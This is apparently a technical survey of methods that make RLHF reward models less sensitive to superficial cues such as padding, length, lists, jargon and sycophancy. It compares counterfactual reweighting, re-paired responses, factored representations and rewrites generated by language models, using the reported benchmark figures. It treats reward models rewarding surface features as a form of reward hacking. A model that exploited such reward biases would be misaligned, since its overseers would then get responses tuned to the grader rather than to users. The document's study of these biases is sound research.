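Suppose the prompt is "How many minutes are there in a day?" and the chosen response is "24 × 60 = 1,440 minutes." The response has no greeting, formatting or filler, so every edit returns an identical copy, which the filter discards. The sample should still get full weight, because the response has none of the features the edits are meant to remove.

Now take the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and this chosen response:

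Water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

Removing the three filler sentences with the verbosity edit would leave 8 of the 46 words. That share, 0.17, is below the default threshold of 0.55, so the filter rejects the copy. The length edit gives the same result, and the other two edits have nothing to change. This sample also gets full weight, although more than four-fifths of the response is padding.

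The first cause is harder to recognise than the example suggests, because the rules miss vagueness, flattery without a stock phrase, and Chinese filler when the list is in English. An unedited response may therefore still contain cues that the rules can't detect.

The filter can also remove only some of a sample's edits. In the egg answer from earlier, the formatting edit passes the filter but the length edit fails. Suppose the formatting and tone edits each move the margin by 0.1, and the length edit would have moved it by 0.8. With no flips, DynaCF averages the shifts from the two surviving edits and gives the pair a weight of 0.9. With all three edits, the average would be 0.33 and the weight 0.67. The sample would still count toward coverage, the share of samples with at least one valid counterfactual, even though the filter removed its most informative edit.

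### What full weight costs

Suppose 30% of the samples are uncovered and have a weight of 1, while the other 70% have an average weight of 0.6. The uncovered samples then make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 42% of the total weight. The table gives their share for other values.

| Samples uncovered | Covered samples average 0.6 | Covered samples average 0.3 | Covered samples average 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
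| 10% | 16% | 27% | 53% |
| 30% | 42% | 59% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% | 77% | 91% |

The right-hand columns matter because DynaCF's weights may fall as the margins grow during training. If the weights do fall, uncovered samples become more influential over time, and each can have up to ten times the influence of a sample at the minimum weight.

The harm depends on why the samples have no valid counterfactual. Suppose half of them have large cues that the filter prevented the program from removing. These samples would make up 15% of the data but account for 21% of the total weight. If working probes had given them a weight of 0.3, they would account for only 7% of the total weight.

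A pair's influence depends on its margin as well as its weight. Under the ordinary loss, a pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.40 for a margin of 0.4 and 0.05 for a margin of 3. Once the reward model scores a padded response far above the other response, that pair has little further effect even at full weight. Most of the damage would come earlier, while the model is still learning to reward padding.

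### No reported coverage rate

Liu and colleagues don't report a coverage rate, either overall or separately for chat, mathematics and code. We therefore don't know how much of the training data DynaCF reweighted, or which row of the table above is closest to their experiments.

The training compute is consistent with an average of about one scored counterfactual per pair, but this only loosely indicates how many samples have counterfactuals. The average could come from one counterfactual for every sample or four each for a quarter of them.

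Coverage rates for each domain would matter even more, because uneven coverage changes the mix of training data. For example, a dataset might be half chat and half mathematics, with an average weight of 0.6 for covered samples and a weight of 1 for the rest. If the program covers 90% of the chat samples and 40% of the mathematics samples, the average weight is 0.64 for chat and 0.84 for mathematics. Mathematics then makes up 57% of the total weight instead of 50%, whether or not its samples contain fewer cues.

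This could affect the earlier comparison of rule sets, in which adding the mathematics rules raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points. The mathematics profile probably leaves more samples uncovered than the default profile, because it has a stricter overlap threshold and a number check. The gain might come from better edits or from giving mathematics samples more weight. Coverage rates for both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

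### Covered samples describe only themselves

Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment without a randomised experiment. They compare treated people with similar untreated people, but some people have no close match in the other group. Statisticians often leave these people out.

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, point out that dropping people from a sample changes the quantity being estimated from the average effect for everyone to the average effect for those who remain. One of their examples uses data on a labour market programme whose participants had very different earlier earnings from the comparison group. Their method for getting the most precise estimate keeps only 312 of the 2,675 people. The estimate for those 312 is far more precise, but it may not apply to the rest.

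In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) decide whom to exclude from the analysis using the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. As a rule of thumb, they recommend discarding everyone with an estimated score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Such people almost always or almost never receive the treatment, so they have few counterparts in the other group. A response that is four-fifths padding similarly lacks a counterpart, because no version without the padding is close enough to the original to pass the filter.

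The parallel is not exact, because DynaCF keeps the uncovered samples in training. It applies more directly to measurements. For example, Liu and colleagues report that margin changes and flips fall after DynaCF training, but they measure this by scoring edited copies, so the result doesn't cover samples without such copies.

Suppose that edits change the margin by an average of 0.30 on the 70% of samples that have a valid counterfactual. The average for the whole dataset is 0.21 if the other samples contain no cues, and 0.51 if removing their cues would change the margin by an average of 1.0. We can't tell from the covered samples which figure is closer. The uncovered samples are not a random subset, because the overlap threshold rejects the largest edits.

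The work by Crump and colleagues also suggests how to report the problem. They select people by characteristics and treatment without looking at outcomes, so they can't tune the selection to produce a desired result. DynaCF's filter has the same advantage because it never uses the reward model's scores. But Crump and colleagues also define the remaining group by observed characteristics, so readers can tell who belongs to it. DynaCF could do the equivalent with a table comparing covered and uncovered samples by domain, language, length ratio and number of Markdown marks.

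### When a clean edit changes the right answer

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) dealt with edits that are easy to make but shouldn't be used. They studied a classifier that predicts whether an online comment is toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of toxicity and "Some people are straight" 2%. The two sentences should get the same score, so a program that swaps identity terms can expose this bias.

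The same swap turns "That's so gay" into "That's so straight". The second sentence is grammatical, but only the first uses the identity term as an insult, so their correct labels differ. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual and argue that training should not push the two sentences' scores together.

They had no program that could recognise asymmetric pairs, so they used a rough rule. Such pairs should be rarer among non-toxic comments, so one version of their training penalised score differences only for those comments. They acknowledge that the rule misses some cases, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that a swap turns into one about "white power".

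Even when the penalty excluded toxic comments, the average gap between the model's predictions for a toxic comment and its swapped versions fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as when the penalty covered every comment. The training had made the model's internal representations of the identity terms nearly interchangeable, and the model used the same representations for all comments.

With the strongest penalty applied to all comments, the new classifier misclassified 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had got right. Garg and colleagues judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new classifier was right in 20 cases where the ordinary one was wrong, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

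For reward models, this suggests that the effects of training on covered samples can spread to uncovered ones. If a reward model learns that headings don't matter in covered responses, it may also stop rewarding them in uncovered ones. That would reduce the problem with full weights, but it could also do harm, because a model that learns to ignore bullet points may ignore them even when the user asked for a list.

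But the effect carried over only weakly to other terms. On non-toxic comments, the strongest penalty cut the gap from 0.140 to 0.002 for the 35 identity terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for held-out terms. By analogy, correcting for headings may help with headings elsewhere but do little about vagueness, which no rule edits. DynaCF should also have a weaker effect than this penalty, because uncovered pairs with large cues still train the reward model to score those cues highly.

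### Dropping or reweighting the sample

Dropping the samples with no valid counterfactual would remove heavily padded responses, but also short, plain ones, which are some of the best examples of responses preferred for their content rather than their style. Crump and colleagues can narrow their question to the people for whom they have good comparisons, but developers of a reward model can't narrow the task this way because the model has to score whatever response it receives.

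One of DynaCF's experiments is also weak evidence against dropping samples. As Liu and colleagues raised the minimum weight, benchmark scores rose and then fell, peaking at a small positive value. Pairs that look suspicious seem to contain some useful information. However, the experiment used samples with measured sensitivity, and samples with no valid counterfactual may be different.

A simple option is to give uncovered samples the average weight of covered ones. In the earlier illustration, a weight of 0.6 would reduce their share of the total weight from 42% to 30%, the same as their share of the data. But it would also penalise responses that have no cues, which the fallback was designed to avoid.

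A better version would set the weight according to why a sample has no valid counterfactual. If the rules made no change, the sample could keep a weight of 1. If they made changes and the filter rejected them all for low overlap, it could get the average weight. The program already has this information, so the filter would only need to record why it rejected each copy. If half of the uncovered samples are of each kind, those with rejected edits would then supply 14% of the total weight instead of 21%. The average is probably still too high for these samples, since their cues are larger than usual, but estimating a lower weight from the covered samples would mean extrapolating to cues larger than any that passed the filter.

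### Loosening the filter or sending the sample to a language model

A looser threshold would cover more samples but allow worse edits. The threshold would have to fall from 0.55 to 0.17 to accept the shortened answer about boiling water, and a program could then delete more than four-fifths of any chat response and still pass the check. That risk is easier to accept for probes than for tie labels.

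Smaller edits avoid this trade-off. If the program removes one filler sentence at a time, the three copies of the boiling-water answer keep 70%, 80% and 67% of its words, and all three pass at the current threshold. The change in score for each copy would show how much one sentence contributes. The average change would understate the effect of all the padding, so the program should add the changes together. The sum is only an estimate, because a reward model may respond to the total length in a way that removing single sentences doesn't show.

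The program could also send the uncovered samples to a language model. If 30% of DynaCF's 40,476 training samples were uncovered, this would take about 12,100 requests. A language model could simplify vague or Chinese responses that the rules can't handle, but its short version of the boiling-water answer would fail the overlap test just as the rule-based one did. So the samples would need another check, such as two-way entailment.

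Results from rule-based edits and language-model rewrites might not be comparable. A rewrite usually changes more wording than a rule does, which can change the margin for reasons unrelated to the cue. Rewriting some of the samples that the rules can edit would show how much larger the margin changes from rewrites tend to be.

### Re-pairing responses across prompts

Some training methods avoid the coverage problem because they need no edited text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, make new pairs by moving existing responses to other prompts. For each prompt, the program takes its two original responses and four more from two randomly chosen examples, then labels the new pairs as follows:

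- An original response beats a response from another prompt. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs.
- Two responses from other prompts tie, as in Crome. This gives 6 pairs.

Every sample therefore gets 14 new pairs, however many cues it contains. For example, when the prompt is the question about boiling an egg, the padded answer about boiling water loses to a terse answer about eggs. The padding that helped the water answer win under its own prompt doesn't help it under this one.

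The training set had 700,000 preference pairs. Many of the new pairs were too easy for an ordinary model, so the team took a random half of them and kept those for which that model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total. They trained Gemma 2 9B to read two responses together and pick the better one, whereas the reward models described so far score each response separately. The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench.

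| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The gains on Chat Hard and Safety were large for a 2024 method, but accuracy on Reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that surface cues matter less in mathematics and code. That could explain why accuracy didn't improve there, but not why it fell. Perhaps the new pairs mostly reward staying on topic, while reasoning prompts require a model to find errors in on-topic answers.

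In theory, the method could also leave a length bias in place. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, while the expanded data was roughly balanced. But the expanded data still included the original pairs, so a model could learn to reward length only when both responses fit the prompt. In practice, RRM clearly reduced the length bias. Language models trained with its judgements wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ties contributed little to this win rate, which was 51.7% without them.

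### Separating the cues inside the model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leave the preference pairs as they are and change the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, works in five steps:

1. The language model converts the prompt and response into one long list of numbers, as in an ordinary reward model.
2. Two sets of small layers compress this list into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512.
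3. The output layer computes the score from the causal part alone.
4. A second output layer tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while training adjusts that part to make the prediction fail.
5. Another layer tries to rebuild the original list from both parts, which discourages them from discarding information.

An extra penalty limits how much information each part carries. Training took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model.

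In the most relevant test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They added it to 30% of all test responses, so it no longer predicted the label. The table gives average accuracy (%) on test data from the same source as the training data, and the change compared with training on clean data.

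| Reward model | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| InfoRM (one compressed part) | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM (two parts) | 70.6 | −1.7 |

CausalRM also did better than two methods that require the user to specify which cue to remove. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, reached 66.7%, and a penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* reached 67.1%. CausalRM's advantage was smaller on clean data, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue and from 67.9% to 70.1% on mathematics.

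It isn't obvious why the method works, because nothing in the loss identifies the added phrase as irrelevant. The phrase predicts the label in training, so the fourth step should push it out of the non-causal part, and the ordinary preference loss should pull it into the causal one. The InfoRM result suggests that compression explains much of the effect, perhaps because a small representation has less room for redundant cues. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered under certain conditions, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the cues vary, and the training loss doesn't use such environments. They also acknowledge that the method assumes relevant and irrelevant features can be separated. This is doubtful for a list, whose relevance depends on whether the user asked for one.

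CausalRM trains without edited text, but its evaluation used edited text to check that the model still responded to content. A simple rule created the content counterfactuals by replacing the correct final answer in a mathematics solution with a wrong one and leaving the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model.

Methods of this kind apply to every sample, but unlike a probe, they don't show which cue affects a particular pair. A developer could combine the approaches by using DynaCF's weights where valid counterfactuals exist and adding RRM's new pairs for the remaining samples. It is hard to predict how well this would work, because the RRM and CausalRM papers report results on benchmarks other than RM-Bench, where DynaCF made its largest gains.

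## Counterfactuals written by a language model

In free-form rewriting, the developer gives a language model a response and a written instruction, and uses the output as the counterfactual. This works for cues that no fixed rule can edit, such as vagueness, and it can change content as well as style. The developer must also decide which response to rewrite and how to label the new pair, and these choices determine how much harm a bad rewrite can do.

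Three training methods differ in what they edit and how they label the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues add an unwanted feature to the rejected response and keep the old label. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) changes a response's length and sets the new label from a reward model's reaction. Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, raises or lowers one quality, such as accuracy, and labels the better version as chosen.

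### Skew and miscalibration

For the test described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write the pairs with a double rewrite, which the next section explains. One version in each pair has more of one feature, such as jargon, than the other. They then computed two numbers:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the version with more of the feature the higher score.
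- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

Skew should match the rate at which people choose the same versions, which need not be 50%. But a reward model can match that rate and still disagree with people on individual pairs. For example, people might prefer the version with a list in pairs 1 to 6 out of ten, while the reward model prefers it in pairs 5 to 10. Both have a skew of 60%, but they disagree on eight pairs, so the miscalibration is 80%.

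Across the five features, the four reward models had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, whereas people clearly disliked jargon and chose that version 20.9% of the time.

The Skywork dataset, on which all four models were trained, may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

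The majority human vote on a single pair is a weak standard for length and sycophancy, because people agreed about as often as they would by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues count agreement on a pair as 1 if all three people agree and 2/3 if only two do. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, because they would all agree a quarter of the time and 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. (The figure is a little lower if they can also call a tie.) Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the test was for.

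### Adding the feature to the rejected response

To correct a reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues make new training pairs from Skywork in four steps:

1. Label both responses in each pair as having or lacking the feature.
2. Select pairs in which neither response has it.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response so that it does.
4. Pair the rewrite with the original chosen response, which stays chosen.

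In the question about the number of minutes in a day, the chosen answer is 1,440 and the rejected one is "A day has about 1,400 minutes". A language model might rewrite the rejected answer with more jargon as "One diurnal cycle comprises approximately 1,400 minutes". The chosen answer ranked above the plain version and should also rank above this one.

The label is safe because most mistakes by the rewriter make the rejected response worse. If GPT-4o also changed 1,400 to 140, the chosen response would still be the better one. The label becomes wrong only if the rewrite makes the rejected response better than the chosen one. This could happen if GPT-4o was told to lengthen a response and added a missing step. A tie label is much easier to make wrong, since any real change in quality breaks the tie.

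They fine-tuned the existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 rewrites per feature, compared with roughly 80,000 pairs in Skywork. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
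| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores stayed about the same. The improvement came almost entirely from vagueness and jargon, the only two features for which the interval around the change excludes zero. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, though either rise could be noise. However, the intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as independent samples even though the test pairs were the same.

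Noise is a less convincing explanation given the skew column, where the values fell for every feature, whether or not they had been too high. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often. Lowering the skew moved the models further from people's choices in both cases, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection.

### Dislike in place of indifference

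The overcorrection follows from the design. In each new pair, only the rejected response contains the feature, so penalising the feature lowers the loss on all the new pairs.

The calculation used earlier for a length bonus shows how quickly this can overcorrect. Take 100 pairs in which only one response has a list, and suppose the list wins in 65.5% of them, as in Skywork. If a reward model ignores the words and only gives lists a bonus, the loss is lowest at a bonus of log(65.5/34.5) = 0.64. Adding 31 pairs in which the list loses reduces the best bonus to zero. Adding 100 instead reduces it to log(65.5/134.5) = −0.72, a penalty larger than the original bonus.

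In the experiment, the fine-tuning data left out most of the original pairs, so there was even less to limit the penalty. The final skew depended on the number of rewrites and the length of training.

Training a reward model to penalize a feature can be reasonable. People chose the version with less jargon about 79% of the time, so a reward model made indifferent to jargon, which is the aim of a tie label, would still often disagree with them. A penalty is harder to justify for lists, which people often prefer.

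Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a combined set of rewrites, with 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew on jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Skew on length fell to 45.2%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9 points on average. A developer could add rewrites for a feature until the model's skew matches the human skew, although this requires human votes for every feature.

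### Changing length and meaning separately

Kim and colleagues deal only with length, but they use both cue and content counterfactuals, in this report's terms. The cue counterfactuals keep the meaning and change the length, for instance by adding or deleting filler, repeating or removing sentences, or paraphrasing. The content counterfactuals keep the length and change the meaning, for instance by removing details or substituting different information.

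GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 rewrites with the same meaning and 471,000 with the same length, using 50,000 preference pairs. These were drawn at random from the pairs in a set of 699,000 in which the chosen response was clearly longer than the rejected one.

To check length, they divided responses into five groups from "very short" to "very long" and treated responses in the same group as equally long. To check meaning, they trained a classifier based on a version of MPNet, the embedding model that handled negation badly. The training may have reduced that weakness, but the classifier rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites that were supposed to keep the meaning. For *Adaptive Distraction*, human reviewers found that 6 to 13% of the edited questions had changed meaning. The texts and the rewriter were different, so the rates need not match, but such a low rejection rate suggests that the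 classifier missed some errors.

They then set aside the original preference labels and used a reference reward model to look for length bias. Suppose the model ranks the padded answer about boiling water above a terse one. GPT-4o-mini shortens the padded answer to the length of the terse one, and the reward model compares the two again. If it now ranks the terse answer higher, its preference has flipped. GPT-4o-mini also lengthens the terse answer, and the preference flips if the reward model ranks that version above the original padded one. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flip, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).

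The training data has two parts:

- For each flip in a length-biased pair, the response that the reference model now prefers is labelled chosen. In the example, the terse answer beats the shortened one, or the lengthened answer beats the padded one.
- For the same pairs, an original response beats a copy of similar length with worse content.

Together these make 412,286 pairs. The first part is risky because the label depends on the reference model. If GPT-4o-mini dropped an important fact while shortening the answer, a good reward model would rightly lower the answer's score, but the procedure would still count the flip as length bias and override the original label, which may have been right. Damage from rewriting can therefore determine the label here, whereas in the design by Bharadwaj and colleagues a damaged rewrite usually leaves a correct label in place.

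It is also not entirely clear which reference model Kim and colleagues used. They call it OpenLLaMA-3B, the same name they use for the language model before preference training. If the reference model's scoring layer was untrained, many of the flips would be arbitrary.

The second part depends on the rewrite being worse. Removing details usually makes it worse, but the listed edits also include elaboration and replacing figurative language with literal descriptions, neither of which necessarily does.

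### Why matched lengths may not remove a length bonus

In both kinds of training pair, the two responses are about the same length, so the reward model can't learn from them to favour or penalise length. This is an advantage over pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature always loses. But the pairs also do little to correct a bias the model already has. If a model adds two points to every long response, the bonus cancels out of the margin when both responses are long. The loss is then the same with or without the bonus, so training doesn't directly remove it.

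The results fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter response.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6 | 24.9 |
| Existing model, with only small added layers trained | 49.7 | 24.8 |
| Existing model, with all its weights trained | 50.6 | 49.3 |
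| Untuned language model, trained on the new pairs | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Training only small added layers, which leaves the original weights unchanged, did not reduce the length bias. Training all the weights removed it, perhaps by overwriting much of what the model had learned. The language model that started without a length bias did not develop one.

However, random guessing would score 50% in both columns. The fully trained model went from badly wrong about short responses to right half the time, and its RewardBench accuracy stayed near chance. On the Chat part of RewardBench, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. These figures don't show whether the model learned to ignore length or its scores became mostly noise.

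Kim and colleagues also report that accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the starting figure appears to be an error. The existing model's scores in the five categories average 29.3%, which would mean that accuracy fell. Choosing at random among four responses would give 25%.

Results were more encouraging for the language models trained with these reward models. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with the fully corrected reward model beat Llama 2 7B Chat 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained with the original reward model. Its responses were about half as long, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Random scores would be unlikely to produce this improvement, so the corrected reward model probably contained some useful information that the benchmarks did not detect.

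### Upgrading or degrading one quality

Crome, which came from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators, rewrites content and never edits a surface cue on purpose. For each preference pair, Srivastava and colleagues have Gemini 2.0 Flash do the following:

1. List five qualities that matter for this prompt.
2. For each quality, list five things in a response that would raise or lower it.
3. Rewrite the rejected response to improve one quality and leave the others unchanged.
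4. Rewrite the chosen response to make one quality worse and leave the others unchanged.

An upgraded response is labelled as better than the rejected response it came from, and a degraded response as worse than its original. Because one response in each pair is a rewrite of the other, the two usually share much of their style.

In one example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To degrade accuracy, it writes instead that greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter". To degrade format, it turns the table into running text, which is a content counterfactual because the user asked for a table.

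The labels on degraded copies are fairly reliable, since an accidental second change will usually make a response worse too. Labels on upgrades are less reliable because the rewriter has to make a real improvement without making anything else worse. A language model therefore checks each rewrite and returns "Pass" only if the intended quality changed substantially and nothing else did. In the global warming example, nine of the ten rewrites passed. The upgrade for conciseness, which had deleted the table's header row, failed.

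Crome adds the ties described earlier, between two answers placed under an unrelated question, to teach the reward model what to ignore. In one example, two summaries of the play *The Chances* appear under a question about two standards for computer cables. One summary is longer, but neither answers the question. Unlike RRM, which re-pairs responses across prompts, Crome can also tie an answer with an improved version of itself. If Gemini tends to add a certain phrase whenever it improves an answer, the tie trains the reward model not to reward the phrase alone.

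### Results for Crome

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardBench for Gemma 2 9B models that read two responses together and pick the better one.

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
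| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

These are averages over three training runs. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points for ordinary training and about 0.1 for the other two methods, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Models that scored each response separately gained less. Their averages were 79.1%, 83.5% and 85.5%, and Crome did worse than RRM on Chat Hard.

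Crome also reduced length bias, although none of its rewrites targeted length. On 761 RewardBench examples whose correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one, ordinary training reached 63.5% accuracy, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. A reward model that recognises content better relies less on length as a clue, as in the earlier regression example.

The gains varied more on RewardBench 2. The overall score rose from 58.0% with ordinary training to 63.6% with Crome, but accuracy fell by about two points on both mathematics and following precise instructions. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scored 74.0% and ordinary training 74.6%. A small loss there is unsurprising because surface cues that predict the labels in the training data also predict them in the held-out pairs.

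### A weaker rewriter

Crome's results depend partly on the language model that writes the counterfactuals. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table also gives accuracy on reWordBench, the altered version of RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 |
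| Crome, rewrites by Gemma 3 27B | 85.2 | 67.9 |
| Crome, rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.8 | 73.1 |

With the weaker rewriter, Crome kept about half of its lead over RRM on RewardBench and somewhat less than half on reWordBench. On Chat Hard it fell behind, scoring 68.8% to RRM's 72.0%. The method still helped, but the result of comparing rewriting with another approach could depend on the rewriter.

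With a stronger rewriter, the reward model might just copy the language model's judgement instead of learning from the counterfactuals. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by having each rewriter judge RewardBench directly. Gemini scored 85.0% and Gemma 83.0%, two to three points below the reward models trained on their rewrites, so the reward models were not simply copying the verdicts the rewriters would have given. However, the rewriters judged without a list of qualities to consider. The reward models had also been trained on UltraFeedback, so the test does not separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the extra data.

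The rewriting cost roughly $120 for about 600,000 responses generated with Gemini, compared with $300 for the computation to train the RRM model. Training RRM on 50% more data did not close the gap in performance, since its RewardBench score stayed at about 82.5%.

### Which tied pairs help

Srivastava and colleagues also compared several ways of making tied pairs. One ties a response with its paraphrase. Another, which they call causally aligned, rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected response's style, then ties the rewrite with the chosen response. The table gives the gain over RRM in percentage points.

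| Tied pairs added to the upgrades and downgrades | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Response and paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content-matched responses | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated questions and content-matched responses | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Upgrades and downgrades alone, without any ties, accounted for 3.5 points of Crome's 5.4-point gain on RewardBench, which suggests that teaching the model to notice content helped more than teaching it to ignore style.

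According to the paper's text, every kind of tie beat the version without ties, but the plotted results don't support this. On RewardBench, paraphrase ties and content-matched ties both scored 0.1 or 0.2 points lower than no ties, a difference too small to matter. On reWordBench, the unrelated-question ties used in the main version scored lowest of all.

The unrelated-question ties lead on RewardBench because they added 7.7 points on Chat Hard; they made little difference on the other subsets. On reWordBench, ties between content-matched responses did best. This is some evidence for ties that keep the original question, although Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites match the content only imperfectly.

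Paraphrase ties gave a small gain on reWordBench and none on RewardBench. The paraphrasing instruction was to keep both style and meaning, so the two versions may not have differed much in the cues that a reward model exploits. A reward model can't learn to ignore headings and bullet points from paraphrases that keep them all.

### A filter that favours mistakes

Crome generates about twenty new pairs for each original one. After the pass-or-fail check, an ordinary reward model trained on the original data predicts the outcome of each remaining pair, and Crome keeps the pair only if the prediction is off by more than 0.2, the same threshold as in RRM. For example, if the model gives an upgraded response a 90% chance of beating its original, the error is 0.1 and Crome drops the pair, but at 60% the error is 0.4 and the pair stays. For a tie, the target is 50%. The final dataset, including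 the original pairs, is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

This saves computation on pairs that the model already handles well, but it does not test validity and tends to keep invalid pairs. If Gemini tries to degrade a response and accidentally improves it, the ordinary reward model may correctly score the new version higher. But the label marks the original as better, so the prediction looks badly wrong and the pair stays.

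For example, suppose that 5% of the rewrites have the wrong label. If the filter keeps 90% of these and 10% of the correctly labelled ones, 14% of all rewrites remain, close to the share that Crome kept. Of those, 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32% have the wrong label. Crome's real figure is probably much lower, since its results would be surprising if a third of its new labels were wrong. But because filtering can raise the share of wrong labels this much, the check before the filter is very important, and a sample for human review should come from the pairs that remain after filtering.

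REFORM, a method from July 2025, starts by generating responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then uses them as training examples. This concentrates training on the model's current weaknesses, including ones that no developer thought to list. It also makes accurate labels critical, because there must be some reason, independent of the reward model, to think that a score is wrong.

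## Unintended changes in rewrites and the double-rewrite correction

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. When GPT-4o was told to change only the opening of a film review, it also corrected "smoe of my favorite stasr" to "some of my favorite stars". If a reward model penalizes typos, the new version will score higher for a reason unrelated to the opening. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give this example in *RATE* and try to cancel such off-target changes by having the language model rewrite every text twice.

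### What else changes

Telling the model to leave the rest of the text alone doesn't prevent unintended changes. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change "nothing" else, and one of Srivastava and colleagues' rewriting prompts for Crome forbids changes beyond those listed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that language models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits.

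*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that prompts to preserve a writer's voice limited what models added to personal narratives, but were less effective at keeping them from removing features such as contractions and the first person. In *CLEAR* (2025), models asked to improve arguments shortened them by about 5 to 37% in most collections of texts but lengthened them by 40% in another. The models also used longer words and a more negative tone.

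Models also make unintended changes when they edit code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs with a known bug and asked for a fix. GPT-5.5, in its "High" setting, produced a working program 82.3% of the time, but its unnecessary edits were over four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

All of this ends up in the measurement:

score difference = effect of the target feature + effect of the off-target changes

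The reward model returns a single score, which combines the effects of the intended and unintended changes. Reading more rewrites won't separate the two effects, because a person can see that the rewrite removed a typo but not how much that changed the score.

### The effect to be estimated

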